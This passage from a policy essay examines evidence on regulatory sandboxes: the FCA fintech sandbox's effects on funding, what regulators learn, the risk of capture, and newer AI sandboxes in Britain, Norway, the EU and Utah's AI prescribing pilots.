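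The 50% is a large proportional rise in a small quarterly chance of raising money. If each quarter were independent and the higher rate lasted two years, a firm's chance of raising money at least once in that time would rise from about 40% to about 54%. This probably overstates the gain, since the effect faded within the two years. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* page cites the study's 50% figure without the underlying rates.

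The 15% figure needs more caution. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so β mixes how often they raised money with how much they raised. It also depends on the unit, because a move from nothing to $1 million adds 0.7 to the logarithm if the researchers count in millions and 13.8 if they count in dollars. The researchers still found a clear rise when they used statistical models that treat the zeros differently. It therefore seems safer to say that entry was associated with more fundraising than to rely on a particular percentage.

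The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), keeps both headline figures and adds that entering the sandbox had a significant positive effect on firms' survival and patenting. The raw survival figures are less informative, because many start-ups fail with or without a sandbox. Chatenay (April 2021) reported in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* that 22% of the participants had gone out of business.

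### Why investors might respond

Entering a sandbox could help a firm raise money by getting it noticed. Investors could also take it as a sign of the firm's quality, which matters because founders know far more about a young company than investors do. Entry could also reduce the cost and uncertainty of regulation, since a case officer helps the firm through the rules and the firm is less likely to discover later that its product breaks them.

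Cornelli and colleagues favour the explanations based on information and regulatory cost. Firms less than five years old benefited, while the effect largely disappeared for older ones. This is what one would expect if investors learned something from the FCA's choice that they could not easily find out themselves, though the researchers accept that publicity could also do more for little-known firms. The number of new investors in a deal rose by about 30%, and the share from the United States increased. The share of all foreign investors also rose by a large amount, but the rise was not statistically significant, so the evidence on foreign investors is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

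The evidence on regulatory cost is indirect. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law or finance gained less from entering the sandbox, perhaps because they needed the case officer's advice less. But these executives may also know more investors, and so have less need of the FCA's reputation.

Most of the extra fundraising came in the first two quarters after firms entered the sandbox. Without the first four quarters, the remaining effect is too small to distinguish from chance. Since a test takes about six months, many investors must have committed their money before the results were in. The researchers conclude that acceptance acts as a stamp of approval. If so, much of the benefit to firms does not depend on what the firm or the FCA learns from the test.

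### A contrary result

Hellmann and colleagues studied firms from the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They matched each sandbox firm with one other high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, and followed the accounts of 46 pairs and the fundraising of 38. Sandbox firms were larger, averaging 22 employees against 11, and raised money in 17.4% of quarters against 12.8%. But they were already ahead before they entered. They raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% after, and none of the tests for a change on entry was statistically significant. On this evidence, the sandbox is good at selecting strong firms but does little to speed their growth.

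Hellmann and colleagues point out that, unlike Cornelli and colleagues, they control for each firm's age as it changes over time. This could matter because start-ups tend to seek money at particular stages, and a firm probably applies to the sandbox when it is nearly ready to launch and needs capital. Some of the firms in Cornelli and colleagues' study may therefore have been about to raise money anyway. The study shows that sandbox firms were not pulling ahead before entry, but this check would miss a need for money that arose around the time of the application.

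The later study is also limited by its small size. Its best estimate is that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of 6. That range includes the 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found, but not a rise of about 7.5 points, which would be a 50% increase on the later study's average rate. Both sets of results are compatible with a modest, short-lived boost to firms that were already better than average at raising money. A comparison with applicants that the FCA only just rejected would be more convincing than either study, since those firms had the same ambitions at the same time. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, but researchers would also need the names of those it rejected.

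### Picking winners

The FCA says it does not pick winners. It tells applicants in its guide that it will not endorse their business, and it counts a request for endorsement against them. Investors may still treat acceptance as an endorsement, and the evidence on timing suggests that they do.

Admission to the sandbox would be an odd endorsement of a firm's commercial prospects, because the panel assesses novelty, benefit to consumers and difficulty with the existing rules, not whether the business will make money. In the FCA's *Theme 4* figures for 2025/26, 59% of refusals cited a lack of need for support and 58% a lack of genuine innovation; some cited both. An investor who took refusal as a bad sign could be penalising a firm whose product the rules already covered.

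Firms left out of a sandbox may therefore lose from it. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, warn that sandboxes may be unfair to competitors, and Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried in 2018 that a regulator running one could become a gatekeeper and slow innovation down. Cornelli and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of an uneven playing field. They found that the same investor, in the same quarter, put about 4% to 6% more into a firm that had entered the sandbox than into other firms. They use this to show that the rise did not come from a general increase in fintech investment. But the same result would appear if investors with fixed budgets moved money from other firms to sandbox firms. Such a shift would also inflate the measured benefit, because the comparison firms would be losing what the sandbox firms gained.

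The researchers think this unlikely, because sandbox firms' deals were tiny next to total British venture capital investment of about £3.8 billion in 2016. That reasoning is fair for the market as a whole, but less so for two start-ups pitching similar products to the same few specialist investors.

Hellmann and colleagues offer the best evidence against the worry. After a firm entered the sandbox, more high-growth start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the existing ones raised money after four quarters. They suggest that competitors copy what a regulator has already accepted. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. They call the industry the "real beneficiary" of the sandbox.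 However, they tested nine time points for each outcome and found the effect at only a few of them, in at most 23 industries, so chance may explain part of it. An industry can also grow while a sandbox firm's closest rivals lose out.

Selection matters more now than it did for the firms in these studies, which were admitted up to 2019. The FCA accepted about a third of the applicants to its first two cohorts, but only 10% of 142 applicants in 2025/26. Admission is probably worth more to the firms that get it now that it is rarer, and many more firms go without it.

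There is no comparable study of how the sandbox affects consumers or the FCA itself. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the sandbox was too new for anyone to measure its effect on consumers or financial stability, and the 2024 version of their paper covers only firms' funding, survival and patents. The FCA's published measures for the scheme cover how many firms apply, how many it accepts and why it rejects the rest, but not what its staff learn from the tests.

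## What regulators learn from sandboxes, and whether firms capture them

Without published measures, anyone who wants to know what regulators learn from sandboxes has to look for traces. Regulators usually report that they learned a lot, and they are probably sincere, but a supervisor can spend a year in interesting meetings with start-ups and then do her job exactly as she did before. If the learning lasts, it should show in at least one of these ways:

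- A rule changes because of a test. The regulator can name the rule that it rewrote, dropped or decided to keep, and the result that settled the matter.
- Skills outlast the people who ran the test. When a case officer leaves, her colleagues can still judge the next product of the same kind.
- The regulator detects harm better. It finds a problem sooner than it otherwise would, or finds it in firms that never entered the sandbox.
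- Others can read the findings. The regulator publishes what it found, including what failed.

Researchers have rarely looked for these things directly. The closest evidence comes from two small interview studies.

*Exploring how social interactions influence regulators and innovators* (Alaassar, Mention and Aas, 2020) draws on interviews with 16 people covering 11 jurisdictions, held between November 2018 and September 2019: nine from firms in sandboxes, six regulators, and a specialist at an international organisation that follows sandboxes. The researchers wrote to 15 sandboxes and 87 people at firms, and most did not take part. The authorities generally chose which official would speak, and an official whose sandbox had taught nobody anything would have had little reason to take part.

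*Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (Fahy, 2022), a chapter of a doctoral dissertation, covers only the FCA's sandbox. It draws on the FCA's publications about the sandbox, interviews with 21 small and medium-sized fintech firms (15 that had taken part and six that had not) and questionnaires from 32. Its evidence on what FCA staff learned therefore comes from firms and the FCA's own publications.

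### Rules that changed after a test

The clearest case of a sandbox test changing a rule comes from Malaysia. WorldRemit, a British money-transfer company, wanted to check its customers' identities online, but Malaysian law required an in-person check, which made it hard to open an account online, especially in rural areas. The central bank let the company try its method in the sandbox, was satisfied with it, and amended the rule so that money-transfer companies could verify customers remotely, for example with selfies.

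The example comes from *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a joint report by a United Nations group on financial inclusion (the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group) and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF). The report draws on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts. According to the report, customers liked the service and the bank found it efficient. It gives no figure for how often an impostor passed the check, which is probably the number a regulator would most want before extending the method to a whole industry. At the time, 59 firms had applied to the Malaysian sandbox, seven were testing and one had finished.

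In other cases, less of the outcome can be attributed to the sandbox test. In Thailand, eight financial institutions tested payments based on a shared QR code standard, which came into use, but a payment standard needs some trial of this kind with or without a sandbox. In Japan, according to a firm that Alaassar and colleagues interviewed, officials consulted it several times on a new law after it proposed an electronic identity check. The firm's lobbying produced that law, which set up the sandbox where the firm could then test its check.

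The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), which drew on 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, reports that regulators in Kenya and Dubai used a sandbox to develop new rules. More generally, early evidence suggested that sandboxes could lead to changes in regulation, but some of the policymakers interviewed thought the real cause was open discussion between regulators and firms. If they are right, a regulator could get the same result without a sandbox.

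The evidence suggests that the FCA learned from firms' tests, but unlike in the Malaysian case, it is hard to tell which test changed which part of the policy. Several firms told Fahy that the regulator had used their tests to form its view of a technology, and its papers on cryptoassets and on distributed ledgers (the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies) imply the same. Christopher Woolard, a senior FCA official at the time, said in 2018 that earlier experiments had "proved invaluable" when the FCA helped to develop a common framework for cryptoassets.

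The best-documented rule changes have let a product into the market. That is unsurprising, since firms apply to a sandbox when the rules are in their way, and the Malaysian rule may well be better for the change. But if regulators were also learning about harm, some tests should have led to stricter rules, and neither interview study gives a clear example.

### Skills, detection and published findings

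The evidence that regulators gain reusable skills from sandboxes is mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are specific. A payments firm told Alaassar and colleagues that its case manager was promoted after their successful test and went on to start blockchain projects with other start-ups. Another firm dealt with officials who had spent their careers auditing money-transfer companies with branches. It thought they had learned how a company could move money safely without meeting the customer, and which departments and skills it needed to do so. A regulator in the Middle East and North Africa described learning that smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, may reduce the legal risk in a transaction while adding a risk that the program will fail.

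Fahy's interviews suggest otherwise. Some firms reported that experienced, fairly senior officers had handled the FCA's early cohorts, while more junior staff, who knew less law and had less authority to make decisions, had handled later ones. A few had seen this themselves across more than one cohort, while others were repeating what they had heard. If they are right, the staff became less expert even as the procedures improved. Firms also trusted the innovation team much more than the rest of the FCA, and some were nervous about returning to discuss new products after they left the sandbox. What the innovation team learned may not have reached the supervisors who would deal with those firms for years.

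There is very little evidence on whether sandboxes help regulators detect harm. One firm in the study by Alaassar and colleagues was audited during its test, and the regulator found several gaps that the firm had to close before getting a full licence. This was useful supervision of one firm, but it does not show that the regulator got better at finding the same gaps elsewhere. Advice desks may have helped more, because a regulator can hardly notice harm from a product it does not know exists. Before opening a desk, over half of the regulators interviewed for the UN and Cambridge report knew little about how many fintech start-ups their country had or what those companies sold.

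Publication is the weakest point of sandboxes. A firm that drops out of the FCA's sandbox, or fails there, does not have to explain publicly what went wrong, so only the firm and the FCA learn from it. Fahy found that other firms wanted to read the test conditions and results, and many suggested that the FCA host a network of former participants.

However, a regulator that promised to publish everything might learn less from firms. A North American firm told Alaassar and colleagues that its regulator had probably passed the firm's advice on to competing asset managers, and the researchers suggest that firms share less when they get little in return. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by publishing results without commercial details, or after a delay.

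### Allen's objections

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has made the fullest case against relying on sandboxes for learning. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), she reviews their first decade and concludes that there are many reasons to doubt that sandboxes teach regulators to protect the public better. Some of her premises have more support than others.

Allen points out that the statistical studies of sandboxes measure what happens to firms, not the effect on regulation. She is right, so governments have little basis for claiming that sandboxes make regulators more capable. But the lack of studies on regulation does not show that regulators learned nothing. The interviews, which Allen's survey does not weigh, are some evidence that they learned something.

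Allen also argues that sandbox firms are the wrong sample. Because they volunteer, regulators learn nothing about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that claim the law does not apply to them. The second group probably includes some of the most dangerous companies in the market. Regulators then choose among the volunteers, which narrows the sample further. At last year's acceptance rate, the FCA would see about 14 firms a year, and under its entry conditions few if any would be the large banks that serve most customers.

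This premise seems sound, and how much it matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. One firm is enough to show that a product can work within the rules, or that a rule makes no sense for it, but not to show how often such products go wrong.

Fahy also warns that FCA officials may come to treat sandbox tests, which Fahy calls "pseudo-experiments", as if they were rigorous, perhaps without noticing. Regulators can run proper experiments with hypotheses and comparison groups, for example by trying different rules in different regions, but the FCA never intended its sandbox to work this way. The FCA refers to sandbox tests in its policy papers, though it does not explicitly use them to justify changes for the whole industry.

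A good sandbox result can be misleading. Suppose 300 customers use a new product for six months and none suffers serious harm. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 people among 100,000 customers. The test would also miss any harm that takes longer than six months to appear, as the harm from bad pension advice usually does. And the regulator chose the firm, which knows a case officer is watching, so its results may be better than those of other firms.

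There is less evidence for Allen's premise about silos. She expects regulators to withhold information from other regulators, at home and abroad, because each wants the firms in its own sandbox to succeed. She compares this with the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their fields. Her prediction is reasonable, but she gives no example of a sandbox regulator withholding information this way. A European regulator told Alaassar and colleagues that it contacted the finance ministry, the European Commission and European supervisors when a new technology did not fit the rules. In Hong Kong, three financial regulators linked their separate sandboxes, and the number of firms testing across them rose significantly. There is more evidence for the divide that Fahy's firms noticed between the FCA's innovation team and its other staff.

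### Whether regulators need live tests

Allen's remaining premise is that regulators can learn without relaxing any rules. Firms seem to value the guidance they get in a sandbox more than the exemptions, so she infers that regulators also learn much of what they do through guidance, which an innovation hub can provide. What firms value is an imperfect guide to what regulators learn, but other evidence supports her conclusion.

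The Monetary Authority of Singapore gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox. Forty of them applied, and about 30 of those later withdrew or went ahead without needing a sandbox, which left about ten, or 7% of the 140. The UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF conclude from experience of this kind that regulators can settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. The Singapore figures came from one official, and some of the firms that withdrew may have given up. But Fahy found much the same in Britain, where firms worked through the legal questions with FCA staff while applying, getting authorised and agreeing a test plan, so none should have remained by the time a test started.

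Advice desks also reach far more firms than sandboxes do. By 2019, sandboxes around the world had supported about 100 firms. The innovation hub run by the Dutch financial regulators had answered questions from about 600, and the FCA's advice service had worked with more than 600. A regulator learns much less from a phone call than from a six-month test, so these figures do not settle which is better. But a regulator with only a sandbox would have a narrow view of its market.

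Sandboxes also take substantial resources, which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated. One developing country had spent 18 months designing its sandbox. Internal consultation alone took about six days each for 10 to 15 senior managers, plus a three-day workshop for around 18 staff, a total of 114 to 144 working days before the first firm applied. One regulator in an advanced economy had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for its sandbox, while another had one person and achieved correspondingly little. The interviewers also estimated, on anecdotal evidence, that around a quarter of regulators had launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted it.

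An agency as poor as the EHRC might learn more by spending the same money on two or three specialists. Live tests are worth their cost when they show how real customers behave and how often a product makes mistakes, which discussion cannot reveal. The Malaysian central bank, for example, could not have judged remote identity checks from a slide presentation. Sandbox participants also generally have to share information with the regulator, as Knight and Mitchell note, whereas a firm that calls an advice desk can choose how much to tell it. The evidence therefore favours answering most questions through a hub and keeping live tests for the few that depend on data.

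### How capture could happen

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it regulates. It can be corrupt, but in sandboxes critics mostly fear cognitive capture, in which officials adopt the firms' outlook without anyone acting in bad faith.

Allen describes two ways a sandbox could lead to regulatory capture. First, officials who hear mainly from firms, and seldom from independent researchers or consumer groups, are likely to absorb the firms' assumptions about which risks are serious. Complicated technology makes this worse, because officials without technical knowledge cannot easily question what they are told. Second, a regulator that has picked and helped a firm has a stake in its success and may become its "cheerleader", a word Allen takes from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern.

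Fahy's interviews contain signs of both learning and capture. The FCA expects firms to work out how its broad principles apply to a new product, then discuss their interpretation with staff. One firm had to write its own test plan, test cases and risk register for an idea that had no precedent, and described itself as "guiding the FCA really deep into our project". Fahy calls the danger legal endogeneity, in which the firms subject to a rule end up deciding what counts as complying with it. In the questionnaire, a third of the firms said one reason they wanted to apply was to help the FCA improve the regulation of products like theirs. They may have been public-spirited, but they also had an interest in how those products were regulated.

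FCA staff sometimes also acted as sponsors, introducing firms to possible partners and occasionally speaking to those partners on a firm's behalf. One firm took a hesitant insurer to see the FCA, and the insurer agreed to take part. A lending firm in the study by Alaassar and colleagues thought regulators cared most about how many companies they got through the programme, so that they would have "a big summary that can be press-released". If officials do have to show good numbers, they have a reason not to fail anyone.

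But the firms in Fahy's study also complained that they had little influence. They found that the FCA did not compromise on actual rules and that trying to change them was futile. Several objected to what they understood to be a requirement to give customers paper documents. The practice suited established companies and the FCA seemed unwilling to challenge it, so any bias there favoured the incumbents. Fahy also looked for "riskwashing", in which a superficial assessment makes a product appear safe, and found no sign that the sandbox's checks were more superficial than the FCA's usual ones. Most firms found them demanding. However, investors and partners sometimes took admission to the sandbox as proof that the risks were manageable, before any test had begun.

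Firms in the FCA's sandbox still needed authorisation, and several found the process no quicker or easier than the ordinary one. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), a fact sheet from the American consumer group Public Citizen, relies heavily on Allen's article and calls sandboxes "a convenient mechanism for evading compliance". That may be a fair description of some proposals, but as a general claim it goes further than the evidence allows.

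### Canada's crypto platforms

The best evidence on what happens after a sandbox comes from Canada, where provincial securities regulators used one to decide how to treat cryptoasset trading platforms, websites where people buy, sell and store digital currencies. Sarro (2025) studied this process in *Sandbox Fictions*. The platforms wanted to enter the sandbox because broad prohibitions in Canadian securities law covered their business. The regulators used their existing powers to waive or modify the rules for each firm individually.

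The regulators did reduce the most serious risk, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' assets. This had happened at the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019, and it happened at FTX, a much larger foreign platform, in 2022. Securities regulators understood the problem because they have long dealt with brokers who misuse client money.

Regulators did worse with unfamiliar risks. Sarro found that they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after customers had suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention. A sandbox is supposed to give early warning of new risks, so this is strong evidence against the claim that it improved detection.

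The temporary arrangements also continued after the platforms nominally left the sandbox. Regulators kept supervising the platforms through individual waivers, and 19 were still operating on these terms when Sarro wrote in early 2025. Regulators sometimes set different terms for different platforms without publicly explaining why. In 2023 and 2024, they also tolerated stablecoin trading on the platforms, although their public statements suggested the waivers did not allow it.

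The practice extended beyond crypto trading. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the regulators' umbrella body, published a list of decisions from the former sandbox. According to the list, AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups, received its terms in October 2016, and regulators amended them in June 2018, March 2019 and at least once more.

It is harder to say whether this is capture. Allen quotes Sarro as finding that the Canadian record lends "at least some weight" to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. Firms benefited from individually negotiated terms and lenient enforcement, but understaffed regulators who did not know what general rule to write for a changing market might have behaved the same way without favouring anyone. Either way, the result is disappointing if sandboxes are judged by whether they change the rules. After years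 of contact with the platforms, the regulators had a set of individual exceptions that other firms could not rely on and the public could not easily follow.

### What defenders of sandboxes can reply

People infer capture from the conditions that favour it far more often than they measure it. Researchers could measure it by comparing how often a regulator takes action against firms that went through its sandbox and against similar firms that did not, or by checking whether its rules moved towards the proposals of firms it had admitted. None of the studies described here has done either. Allen's argument shows that sandboxes create a risk of capture, and Fahy's interviews make that risk more believable, but neither shows how often capture happens.

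Ahern (2021), in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, describes the sandbox as a stopgap that gives regulators first-hand understanding of a technology while its risks are still unclear. Regulators that keep their distance may write rules for something they do not understand. Avoiding new firms would not protect them from cognitive capture either, because they would still hear from established ones. This is a good argument for contact with firms but a weaker one for relaxing rules, since an innovation hub also provides contact.

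Good design can also limit the risk. *The Legal Innovation Sandbox* (Ford and Ashkenazy, 2024), which draws on experience in finance to study sandboxes for legal services, argues that success will depend on how well regulators implement them. *Learning from Practice* (2025), a paper in favour of sandboxes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, argues similarly and offers recommendations to both regulators and participating firms. Allen accepts that careful design can reduce some of the dangers, though not remove them, and wants governments to ask first whether they need a sandbox.

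The studies suggest that a regulator could publish the terms and results of every test, including the failures. It could also ask consumer groups and independent researchers to comment on test plans, so that firms were not its only source of information. Sarro recommends monitoring products after they leave the sandbox and deciding in advance when general rules must replace individual waivers. He would also drop the promotion of innovation as a separate goal and use sandboxes to test new ways of achieving the ordinary goals of regulation, such as protecting consumers. Fahy warns against making sandboxes so formal that they work like traditional regulation, because much of their benefit comes from informal conversation.

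These precautions take staff time, so understaffed regulators are the most likely to skip them. They are also the most exposed to capture, because they have the least knowledge of their own with which to check firms' claims.

### Learning about products and learning about technology

A sandbox can both build a regulator's expertise and serve industry. The Malaysian test gave WorldRemit a market and the central bank a better-informed rule. But the two aims compete when a regulator decides how to run the scheme. Firms want quick admission, help with their business plans and silence about their failures. A regulator trying to learn would admit some awkward cases, spend more time recording what happened and publish it. Schemes usually report how many firms they have helped, which gives staff more reason to focus on what firms want. Regulators may still learn, but their learning tends to be a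 by-product that nobody is responsible for securing.

Nearly all the examples of what regulators learn from sandboxes concern products and the law, such as how a remote identity check works, which rules a money-transfer app triggers, and where the rules make no sense. This knowledge is valuable, and sandboxes seem a decent way to get it. Examples of regulators learning about the underlying technology appear much less often in the record. The European regulator that described how it improved its technical understanding of blockchains credited experiments with a technical university, not firms in its sandbox.

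Firms did much of the translation. One told Fahy that in the sandbox it had learned to "verbalize a lot of things that were written down in code", and others had learned to present their products in terms that financial professionals would understand. This makes conversations easier for the regulator, but it also lets officials follow them without learning how the code works. That may be enough for an app that moves money, because the firm wrote the code and can answer for it. But a bank that rents a frontier model can show the FCA what its agent does for customers without being able to explain how the model will behave in situations that neither the bank nor the developer has tested.

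## Sandboxes for AI products

Several regulators now run sandboxes for AI. These might teach officials more than the fintech sandboxes did, because they test the technology itself and staff can hardly avoid asking how it works. But the regulators still depend on firms to volunteer products, and they leave most of the technical work to those firms or to contractors.

### Finance

The FCA runs two such schemes. In AI Live Testing, firms use an AI system with real customers, with guidance from the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. The first cohort began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. Those firms explored AI for complaints, debt resolution and financial advice, among other uses. Eight more, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began testing in April 2026,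 with uses such as money-laundering checks and agentic payments, in which an AI agent makes the payment (Retail Banker International, 2026).

At least 15 firms have joined Live Testing, a tiny share of those the FCA regulates. But the choice of firms is better than in the main sandbox, which rarely admits large banks. A fault in a Lloyds product could affect far more people than a fault in a start-up's.

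The FCA also seems to get more technical information from these firms. *Live Updates*, a tracker of regulatory news, describes three phases: discovery, a check of the firm's framework for evaluating its system, and tests of the system itself. Firms are expected to document the model, the risks of the setting, human oversight, evaluation and controls. FCA staff therefore practise judging how a firm tests its AI, the skill they most need if they are to rely on firms' evidence. But much of the specialist knowledge belongs to Advai, and the FCA will lose it when the contract ends unless its own staff have learned it.

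There is no evidence yet on whether they have. The FCA (2025) promised to publish an evaluation when it set up the scheme, and the FCA (2026) has since said it will appear in the first quarter of 2027. It also promised a report on good and poor practice before the end of 2026. It has reported a 49% rise in applications to its main sandbox and a related advice service, but that figure measures demand from firms.

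The FCA's other scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, lets firms experiment with AI at an earlier stage, before they have a finished product. The chip maker Nvidia supplies the computing power and software, which helps small firms that could not afford the equipment. The FCA probably learns less from this scheme than from Live Testing, since the firms experiment on a supplier's machines and Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling them its products later. The FCA does not appear to have published an evaluation of this scheme either.

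### Medical devices

The MHRA, the medicines regulator, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for AI that counts as a medical device. To get in, a product must be new, have the potential to benefit patients, and raise a regulatory problem that is ready for testing. The MHRA stresses that selection is not approval. It accepted 4 of 36 applicants in the pilot, which began in April 2024, and 7 of 51 in the second phase, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The seven included software that writes clinical notes, a common use of large language models in hospitals.

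MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* explains that the firms pay for and run their own tests and find their own data. The MHRA helps plan each test and sees the results. The partners are well chosen. They include the health department and Team AB, which represents approved bodies, the organisations that assess higher-risk devices before manufacturers can sell them. Lessons from the Airlock can therefore reach the people who will assess the next product.

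The MHRA has published much more about the Airlock than the FCA has about its sandbox. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) contains four case studies, lessons from an independent evaluation of the programme, and recommendations for changing the rules. The MHRA followed it with a report on the second phase, which ended in March 2026. That report's recommendations included guidance on how manufacturers should measure the performance of AI in diagnostic tests and plan for changes to a device after approval.

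These are specific findings from tests, which most fintech sandboxes cannot show. They are still only recommendations. The pilot report states that it is not formal guidance, and the MHRA has passed the findings to a national commission that is advising it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The main measure of success will be whether those rules change. The health department has given the programme £3.6 million to continue, more than the entire 2025 fund for regulators' AI pilots. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened applications for a separate Airlock for AI in mental health, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

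### Norway

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened a sandbox for responsible AI in autumn 2020. It works more like an innovation hub than a sandbox, because participants must still obey the law. However, according to Dresner and Linkomies in *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications*, the authority does not intend to take corrective action against them while they take part. Staff and participants together work through the legal questions a product raises. Projects on Datatilsynet's list include digital monitoring of patients at home, an identity check based on face recognition, and a university's use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

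Applicants can also show a regulator where the market is going. DataGuidance's *Norway* reports that all four projects in the fifth round, announced in December 2023, explored generative AI, though the authority had not planned this focus. A regulator that set its own research programme might have reached the subject later.

An official at the authority said in 2022 that, after a year and a half of the sandbox, staff were having discussions about AI that they could only have dreamed of a year before. They had needed to understand the technology, the law and the business together. This is one participant's opinion, but it describes a change in what staff could do, which regulators' accounts of fintech sandboxes rarely do. The authority also commissioned an outside evaluation, *Evaluering av Datatilsynet sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, which had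 an academic from the University of Agder's department of information technology as its adviser. Other regulators could copy that arrangement.

Stø, the company behind a new system to stop abuse of Norway's electronic identity, worked through the legal issues with the financial regulator and the data protection authority, Datatilsynet. Datatilsynet then drew on the project when it advised the ministry on changing the rules. However, Stø wrote the final report, so the public is reading the company's account of the regulators' advice.

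In Norway, the authority mainly learned how data protection law applies to AI products. Applying that law is its job, but this knowledge would not equip its staff to test whether a model resists hostile inputs.

### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, open an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies.

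On paper, the EU's scheme puts more emphasis on regulators' learning than the FCA's first sandbox did. The Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the scheme's aims, and the authority must write an exit report on each project that covers what it learned. The public can read the report only if both the firm and the authority agree, so failures may well stay private.

The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before then, less than a typical six-month test takes, so its officials will probably learn how the rules work by enforcing them.

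### Utah

The boldest tests are in Utah, where the state lets AI make some prescribing decisions. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a small state agency, can suspend rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, whose system has renewed existing prescriptions for Utah residents since January 2026. A patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, answers some questions and pays $4. The system can renew about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes, asthma and blood pressure, but it cannot issue new prescriptions or handle controlled drugs.

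The two sides signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. In return, Doctronic sends monthly reports listing how many prescription renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, complaints, and a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report any harm it learns of. The company is fully responsible for monitoring its system, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

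Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-authored the study. The pilot covers a different kind of decision, whether a patient should stay on a medicine.

Utah has the opposite problem from Britain. The five specialists who oversee its pilot know about AI, but none is a doctor, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every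 refill. According to News From The States, the state also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted their changes.

The office seems to have learned something since then. About three months into the pilot, it published a frank account, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy). Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but an outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. In May 2026, the office wrote a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' health records. When it announced more pilots in October, it brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems,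 Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Some of this may be a response to the doctors' criticism rather than to anything the office saw in the data. But regulators running fintech sandboxes rarely published as much during a test.

### What 100 or 500 prescriptions can reveal

In one of the new pilots, Nolla Health's AI goes beyond renewals and writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. The safeguard is a three-stage physician review, described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

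Whether that is enough depends on how rare the errors are. If the AI makes a serious mistake in a proportion p of cases, independently each time, the chance that n cases include at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a mistake happens once in 1,000 cases, the chance that it appears in the first 100 prescriptions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The chance rises to about 39% after 500 prescriptions, so Nolla would more likely than not finish the first two stages without its reviewers seeing the mistake.

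Doctronic's stages are longer. Its physicians review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The table gives the chance of at least one mistake in each number of cases.

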